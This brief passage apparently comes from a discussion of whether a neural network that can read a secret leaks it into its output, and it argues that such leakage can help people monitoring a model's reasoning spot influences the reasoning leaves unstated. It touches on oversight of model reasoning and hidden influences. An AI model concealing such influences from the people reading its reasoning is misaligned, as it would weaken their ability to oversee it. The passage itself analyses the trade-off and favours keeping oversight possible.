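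Even if the claim is right about themes, it applies only to a network that can read the secret. Keeping the secret from the network avoids the trade-off whenever the task allows it. Leakage is also sometimes useful, because it can help people who read a model's reasoning notice an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention.
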